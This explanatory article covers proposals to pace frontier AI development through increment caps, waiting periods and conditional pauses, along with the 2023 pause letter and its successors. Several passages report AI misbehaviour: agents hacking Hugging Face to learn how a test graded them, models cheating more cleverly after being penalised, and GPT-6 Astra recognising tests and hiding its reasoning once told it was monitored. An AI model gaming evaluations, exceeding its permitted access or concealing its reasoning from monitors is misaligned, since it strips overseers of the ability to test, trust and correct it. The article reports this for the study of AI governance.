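# Limiting the step between AI model generations and setting minimum intervals between them

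## What are increment caps, minimum intervals and conditional pauses?

Increment caps, minimum intervals and conditional pauses are ways of slowing the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An increment cap limits how far a new model may exceed the last one that evaluators tested. A minimum interval is the time that must pass between one model, or one stage of a model's development, and the next. A conditional pause is a stop that begins when a developer fails to meet a stated safety condition, or ends when the developer meets one.

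Some people support such measures without wanting to halt AI. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still argued for slowing down. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*: he would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He still finds the waiting period in Amodei's plan promising, and mainly wants it to be longer.

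### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level in existence, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training starts with pretraining, for which the developer gathers a very large amount of text, code and other data. A program then adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor. During pretraining, the model also gains abilities that nobody designed and that developers have found hard to foresee.

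Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Pachocki treats post-training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, though he grants that newer methods can make the two phases harder to distinguish.

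The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for unintended behaviour, though in practice some testing goes on throughout. After that, the company's own staff can use the model in their work, including research on the next model. Release to customers is a separate step and may come much later. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's pledges, the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Anthropic has also delayed the two steps independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions that the company pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. A rule about release therefore need not affect internal use.

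Version numbers are a poor guide to what counts as a new generation. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the same month it had planned to start pretraining its next model before moving the start to January. Customers got new products even though the next base model (the output of pretraining, before any post-training) was delayed.

Counting each new pretraining run as a new generation draws a clear line but misses much of the progress that comes after pretraining. OpenAI has published a graph of how well its successive models predict unseen text, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through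 a problem step by step before they answer. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The graph rests on a small set of test data, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artifact of measurement. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, also finds that developers increasingly look to post-training for their gains.

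The alternative is to count any model that is significantly more capable than its predecessor, whatever made it so. Amodei's proposal for legislation uses wording of this kind, as does the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself, which covers each model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Avery Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This definition suits the purpose better because the danger comes from what a model can do, whichever phase of training produced the ability. Its drawback is that somebody has to judge what "significantly" means.

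### Training compute

Compute is the processing power that AI runs on, supplied by specialised chips and the data centres and electricity behind them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how a frontier company divides its compute between serving customers with existing models (called inference), research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Compute used for one of these is unavailable for the others.

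Training compute is narrower. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, estimates that GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵.

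Differences in training compute between models are usually measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. GPT-4 used about 67 times the training compute of GPT-3, a step of 1.8 OOM. Gemini Ultra used 2.5 times as much as GPT-4, a step of 0.4 OOM. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to May 2024.

Compute matters to regulators because it can be measured and because more of it has generally produced better models. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to greater scale. Much of the rest comes from better methods, so some proposals count "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for those methods.

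### The three instruments

An increment cap limits how far a developer's next model may exceed its last evaluated model in training compute or measured capability. For example, a compute cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) would prohibit training a model with more than 1.6 times the compute of the last evaluated one. Under this cap, OpenAI would have needed nine steps to get from GPT-3 to the size of GPT-4, testing each of the eight intermediate models before training the next.

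The cap does not limit how soon one model can follow another. A company with enough chips could train and test those eight models back to back and reach the same end point. Training all eight from scratch would use about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4, but a rich company could afford that.

A minimum interval restricts timing without limiting the size of the step. Its most common form in current proposals is the waiting period, which starts at a specified event, such as the end of training, and bars a specified use of the model until the period ends. Under Amodei's version, for example, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Other intervals could delay public release or the start of the next pretraining run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rolling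 variant, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

If the only rule were a minimum interval, a developer could wait out the 90 days and then start using a model 67 times the size of the last one. It could also continue its research during the wait with the models it already has. Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such a wait and found that it would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) only modestly, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Their result depends on the assumptions of a single forecasting model, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

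A conditional pause lasts until a stated condition is met, rather than until a set date. Pachocki has proposed one in which developers would agree on limits for their models and commit not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* quotes him. He would express the limits partly in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better.

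Such a pause has no fixed length. It never takes effect if researchers reach the milestone before any developer comes near the limit, and it becomes a permanent ban if they never reach the milestone. The outcome also depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. Anthropic combined a date with a condition when it postponed pretraining for at least six weeks and said it would extend the delay if safety and security work had not gone well enough by January. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as well enough.

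These instruments can be combined so that each covers a gap in another. A cap and an interval together set a maximum rate of growth per year, which neither does alone. Pachocki's longer-term idea joins a condition to something close to a cap. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes it as a first limit, a statement of what developers must achieve before going past it, and eventually a framework of successive limits. The distance from each limit to the next would then work as an increment cap, and developers would have to meet a condition before passing each limit.

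### Fixed ceilings and evaluation triggers

A fixed ceiling prohibits any training run above a stated size, regardless of the previous model's size. It stays the same until the law changes, whereas an increment cap rises each time a model passes its evaluation. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a fixed ceiling under which states would ban training above a set amount of compute and check that other states do the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar ban, which it calls the "Compute Pause Button".

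Under a ceiling, developers can still look for better methods that get more out of the same number of operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, estimated the compute behind each, and estimated what fraction developers could still have found under ceilings of various heights. Most ceilings made little difference. Those that might slow the search for methods were 10 to 100 times below the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. The regime in *The Closing Window* therefore also restricts some research, including work on making general-purpose AI more capable.

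Similar terms are used for different rules. That study uses "compute caps" to mean fixed ceilings. Lifland's "AI R&D compute caps" limit how much of its compute a company may spend on AI research and development. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule with a similar aim, under which companies would have to devote, for example, 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. None of these rules is an increment cap, because none compares a new model with the last one.

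An evaluation trigger requires a developer to test a model again after a set amount of growth or a set time, for instance when training compute has quadrupled since the last test or after six months. It doesn't limit growth, so a developer could increase training compute a hundredfold if it ran the tests on time. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a similar rule based on events instead of growth. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally.

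By itself, that duty only produces a document. The same outline would also let the government block a training run, internal deployment or commercial release that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, so a bad assessment could lead to a conditional pause. When a company says it will "re-evaluate" at some level of growth, it matters whether bad results would require anything to stop.

### Recursive self-improvement

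Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes it as a broad spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to make chip arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, that successor would build the next, and so on. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warned that full RSI might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, and that the methods for securing and monitoring them would matter much more.

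Measures to slow AI development became a higher priority in 2026 because the early part of this spectrum had become visible inside the companies. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If each model shortens the work of building the next, the time for testing shrinks with every generation unless a rule preserves it.

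## Why would smaller steps and longer gaps make AI safer?

The safety argument for slowing down is that developers learn from the faults they find in one model and apply those lessons to the next. Tests on one model better predict how the next will behave if the next is only slightly stronger. Finding and fixing faults takes months, and AI companies now improve their models faster than they can do that work. Limiting the step between models would make the tests more informative, and a minimum interval would give developers time to find and fix faults. Critics dispute each part of this argument.

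### Learning from one model to fix the next

Amodei uses this idea to justify the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has adopted for its own frontier models. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, he concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 or more he wants. But he argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor, and gives people more time to study the new model first. A fault they miss could spread to the next model, since the new one may write code or filter data for it.

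In the summer of 2026, a test at OpenAI exposed a serious fault that developers could learn from. Hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the agents did this to find out how the test graded them. An obvious remedy is to penalise such behaviour in training.

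In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training models on human feedback, argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable yet. If he is right, a developer could work carefully through ten generations and end up with a model whose cheating is harder to detect. Christiano still wants to slow down now, so that security, governance and risk management are good enough to stop development later if necessary. On his view, researchers would need the gap between models partly to check whether a fix worked or just hid the problem.

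Lessons from earlier models may also stop applying once a model can recognise a test. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that researchers found GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could do so about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. Developers would learn little about a model that can recognise tests from years of good results with models that couldn't. Experience with models that people can easily switch off also wouldn't show how a model would act if it could prevent that.

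Supporters of small steps can reply that the testers did notice the change in Astra. After a much larger jump, they might have faced a model that recognised every test and gave no sign of it. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for a position between those of cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety researchers who expect alignment (getting models to act as people intend) to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

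### Predicting the next model from the last

A test result describes only the model tested, so a developer deciding whether to build a stronger one has to extrapolate. The main argument for limiting the step between generations is that extrapolating further leaves more room for error.

Abilities may not grow smoothly, though, so even a small step could cross a dangerous line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses a chart of an index that combines many tests. He thinks the chart points to a general acceleration once it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. He grants that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, though he always doubted that reading. Even if he is right, a single dangerous ability could appear abruptly while the index rose smoothly.

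A small step does limit how far a developer can overshoot a danger threshold. If a dangerous ability appears in the sixth model of a series, tests can find it before the developer trains a much stronger seventh. This assumes that the sixth model does no irreversible harm and that the tests work. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

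Even with private data, reviewers can disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### Work that takes calendar time

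More money does not always make safety work faster. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Around the same time, Anthropic finished training two unreleased models, one in August or September and the next in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. At that speed, reviewers will usually finish their report on a model after its successor has been trained.

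Companies also need time to improve their security. Christiano worries that if a company with weak security built a very powerful model and then delayed its release, someone might steal it or the techniques behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's advice as pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. A slowdown that started only when the danger was obvious might come too late.

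But companies could waste the time they gain, or use it to make models more capable. Amodei said Anthropic would use its six-week pretraining delay to strengthen security and improve alignment, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Because the rest of its capability research can continue meanwhile, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model. A rule could address this problem by ending the wait only when safety work is complete. Lifland also sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

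AI might also speed up safety research, in which case calendar time would matter less. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but cautions that people may not be able to trust its work. Someone then has to check that work, and the checking may not speed up as much as the research.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to raise capability by four units on some agreed scale. It can do this in one step or in four equal steps, and it can use each model immediately or study it for three months first. The risks below are invented, and adding them together is accurate enough for small percentages.

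Three illustrative models show how risk might depend on step size, elapsed time or both. In the first, the risk of each step, in per cent, is the square of its size, so a step of four carries a 16 per cent risk and a step of one carries 1 per cent. In the second, each unit of capability carries a 4 per cent risk however the developer divides the climb, and three months of study halve that risk. In the third, the risk of each step is the square of its size, and three months of study halve it.

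| Developer's approach | Total wait | Risk if it depends on step size | Risk if it depends on time | Risk if it depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of four, no wait | None | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Four steps of one, no wait | None | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| One step of four, then a wait | 3 months | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Four steps of one, a wait after each | 12 months | 4% | 8% | 2% |

If only step size matters, the cap provides all the risk reduction and waiting just adds delay. If only time matters, a cap without a wait achieves nothing, and adding a cap to the wait adds nine months for no benefit. If both matter, combining the cap and the wait cuts the risk from 16 to 2 per cent.

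If risk grows with the square of step size, one large step is riskier than several small ones that cover the same distance. If risk grew only in proportion to step size, dividing the distance into smaller steps would make no difference. Sceptics argue that smaller steps would not help with sudden abilities either. If a dangerous ability appears at some unknown point and does its harm before anyone can test the model, the developer will reach it with large or small steps, and only stopping short of it would help. The benefit of waiting also disappears if the developer spends the three months on something other than safety work. Nobody has measured how risk actually varies with step size.

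### Is capability outrunning safety work?

The best evidence on how fast AI capabilities are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

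METR examined internal test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

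The result depends a lot on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

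Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, where those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In June, Anthropic had similarly said that an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merged per day almost certainly overstated the true gain.

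Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR also thought Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

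The writer Ramez Naam thinks measurements of this kind give a misleading picture of real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He looks at the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. It is about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, about 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening.

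He suspects benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which is close to METR's own caveat. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since companies also spend on staff and experiments.

But Naam's figures don't refute METR's. The two sets come from different companies, and AI could fail at most long tasks while still helping researchers to improve models twice as fast. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet do research alone. Naam's evidence is a better reason to doubt that fully autonomous AI research is close. If he is right, a cap on measured capability would constrain companies less, because slower progress would seldom reach it, but a waiting period would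 delay them either way.

Both sets of figures measure capability, not how fast safety work is advancing. The claim that safety is falling behind rests largely on expert judgement and on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki, for example, warned in September that alignment and monitoring techniques might soon be inadequate. TechRadar's *We can't control AI* reports that he thinks OpenAI is losing some of its ability to monitor models through their chain of thought, as their reasoning grows more complex and they get better at manipulating it.

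### How much time is needed?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that humans can keep control of AI only if oversight stays ahead of capability. In Mowshowitz's summary, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and the trustworthy systems would need to stay strong enough to keep misaligned ones (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from becoming able to endanger the world. Barak believes people will quickly lose control on the current path, so his plan requires a cap on the rate of progress. He admits that he knows no good way to set or implement one.

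Slowing down helps Barak's plan only if oversight improves faster than capability during the slowdown. If both slow equally, the world reaches the same dangerous point later but no better prepared.

Estimates of the time required vary widely. Amodei speaks of gaining an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project wants many years because it aims to make the risk very small before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align such a system within a year or two, even with AI helping them. Christiano would make the amount of time depend on readiness.

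Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland thinks nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and so would stop first. The length of a slowdown also determines who has to take part. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a one-year slowdown in the United States alone could erase that lead.

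## What did the March 2023 call for a six-month pause ask for, and what came of it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, made the best-known early request for more time, calling on AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. No general pause followed, and later campaigns each asked for something different.

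### The terms

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked "all AI labs" to halt immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". It is dated 22 March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public a week later. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

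The pause would not have affected most AI work. Two days after the letter's launch, the Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that companies could continue other research and keep existing products on the market. Very few developers could train models as large as those the pause covered.

Developers and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared, externally audited safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make AI-generated content identifiable, certify systems, and settle who pays when AI does harm. The proposals also included public funding for safety research and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

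When Fortune (2023) covered the launch, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added some false names after the text leaked early. It counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and 31,810 by August 2026, so most of the signatures came in the first six weeks. Its list of prominent signatories included three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

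### What the demand left out

The six-month pause was a minimum interval that would have started immediately and applied only once, whereas the waiting periods proposed today would restart with every new model. While it lasted, the pause would also have capped new models at the level of GPT-4. It did not limit the size of the next step, so a company could have resumed in late September with a model a hundred times larger.

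The signatories quoted a recent OpenAI statement which suggested that leading developers might "at some point" agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". They replied "That point is now", but asked for a six-month pause rather than a cap on growth.

The letter also did not specify how to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's FAQs suggested training compute as a good proxy and a pause on runs above "some threshold", but gave no number. Outsiders had only estimates of GPT-4's compute. The FAQs also described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different rule because post-training can make a model more powerful without making it larger.

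The letter did not name anyone to check compliance. Checking would have required a way to track large stocks of chips, which the letter listed among the things to build during the pause.

The letter's biggest gap was that it gave no rule for deciding when to resume. It said developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but it asked for a pause of "at least" six months rather than one that depended on that test. The Institute conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, a defence that gets weaker with every month added to finish the work.

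The call's chosen precedent was a halt that ended with agreed rules rather than on a set date. In the 1970s, scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) because of possible hazards. Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference then agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely.

### The replies in 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he wanted to shut everything down.

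Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doubted that a pause could be enforced and called it impractical without government involvement, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman questioned the motives behind it, claiming that Musk and others wanted time to catch up with their own products. Musk had just bought thousands of graphics processors for an AI project. That shows he planned to keep working on AI himself, though it has no bearing on whether the other signatories were right.

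In *Is it time for a pause?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) sympathised with the call. She wanted AI development to slow down immediately, but worried that a single short pause would achieve little. If companies went straight back to work afterwards, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show. She preferred to have outside auditors test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities.

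She also thought the demand would fall almost entirely on OpenAI, because hardly anyone else could train a model larger than GPT-4 within six months. Rivals might use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then feel pressure to follow the pause with an even bigger training run than it had planned. This is one version of the worry that a pause leads to a larger jump afterward.

Piper wanted developers to stop and test, "make models slightly bigger", then stop and test again, all the way to transformative AI. This amounts to an increment cap combined with an interval, although she gave no numbers for either. The pause she considered most important would come when the next model might be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and it would last as long as alignment research needed.

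In September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would do harm even if the world agreed on one. Belrose thought the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Belrose also expected alignment research to stall without new models to experiment on, leaving plausible but false theories unchallenged. The tyranny argument applies to a long, compulsory, worldwide ban and has little force against a voluntary six-month pause.

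The argument about research is harder to dismiss, though Piper disagreed with it. She thought models as good as GPT-4 had finally given researchers something useful to study, and she expected five years of work on them to produce a lot of progress. Who is right depends on how quickly researchers run out of things to learn from existing models.

The same month Belrose's essay came out, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who already thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether it was possible or whether it would help. They came closest to agreeing that a successful pause would require governments to ban models above some amount of training compute and monitor the chips. The 2023 letter was a request that companies stop, which was the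 weakest option by that standard.

### What the developers did in the six months

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 and would not start "for some time". He complained that an early version of the letter had claimed otherwise. OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between the end of training and its release, so he agreed with part of the letter's aim. But he said the letter "lacked technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he thought it ignored the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

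On 10 May Google released PaLM 2, a language model that it built into more than 25 products, and announced in Ghahramani (2023), *Introducing PaLM 2*, that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". The release did not break the letter's terms, which covered only training, but training Gemini probably did. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini's largest version, which Google announced that December, used more training compute than GPT-4, though Google did not say in May which versions it was training.

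So the company the demand seemed to target was complying by accident, while a competitor was apparently doing what the signatories wanted to stop. A company between two large training runs can observe a six-month pause without changing its plans, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is deliberately holding back.

Other parts of the industry sped up. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) describes Meta and Amazon moving resources into AI during these months and concludes that the supposed pause was "more like a firing gun". The timing doesn't show that the letter caused the rush, since ChatGPT had already started a commercial race.

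### What the Institute said afterwards

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that competition had kept executives from stopping because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". He told Semafor's Reed Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI should slow down, and he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked.

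In March, though, the Institute had called a coordinated pause by the competing companies its "central hope". Both can be true, but Tegmark's later account makes the failure look more planned than it did at the time. He has a better case on the public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and notes that the White House obtained safety commitments from companies while foreign regulators hurried to finish their rules. The letter's influence on these changes can't be separated from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4 themselves.

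When the six months ran out, the Institute called for regulation rather than another six-month pause. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) proposed that companies register large concentrations of computing power and that regulators audit powerful systems. Companies would have to prove such a system safe to get a licence to deploy it. The Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the "steering wheel and brakes" needed to halt dangerous development "don't even exist right now". One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that there had been much talk and no new laws.

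The new demands would make companies wait until they had shown that a system was safe, rather than until a set date. Tegmark compared this to the way drug companies must satisfy regulators before selling a medicine. He expected such standards to bring about pauses on their own.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute took the condition much further in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

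More than 800 public figures signed at the start, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. By August 2026 there were 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as on the 2023 letter.

This is a conditional pause with no minimum length. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Compared with the 2023 letter, it has a rule for ending the restriction but is less specific about where the restriction begins. The statement's page describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Institute's press release says "most". Under either wording, developers cannot be sure before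 training whether a model will qualify, and the signatories didn't say who would judge the scientific consensus or measure public support. Meanwhile, a company could keep building stronger models below that level as fast as it liked.

The Institute cited a poll as evidence of public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts undecided respondents as opponents.

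### The employees' statement of July 2026

The next major appeal came from staff at the leading developers, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

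Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people signed on the first day. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, an AI company led by former OpenAI staff. None of them appears on the Institute's list of prominent signatories from 2023.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down and left open whether and when to use it, though some coverage described the letter as a call to slow down now, including Hadas Gold's CNN article *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks leaving this open was deliberate and clever. By separating preparation from action, preferring "pacing" to "pause" and not spelling out the worst dangers, the drafters let people sign who were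 not convinced it was time to act.

Because of that breadth, the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown. The signatories' personal comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the effort only if it was international and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

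Some campaigners think preparing for a pause is not enough. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* treats the idea of building a "pause button" as an evasion, arguing that if the industry's project is to replace people, the sensible response is to stop it.

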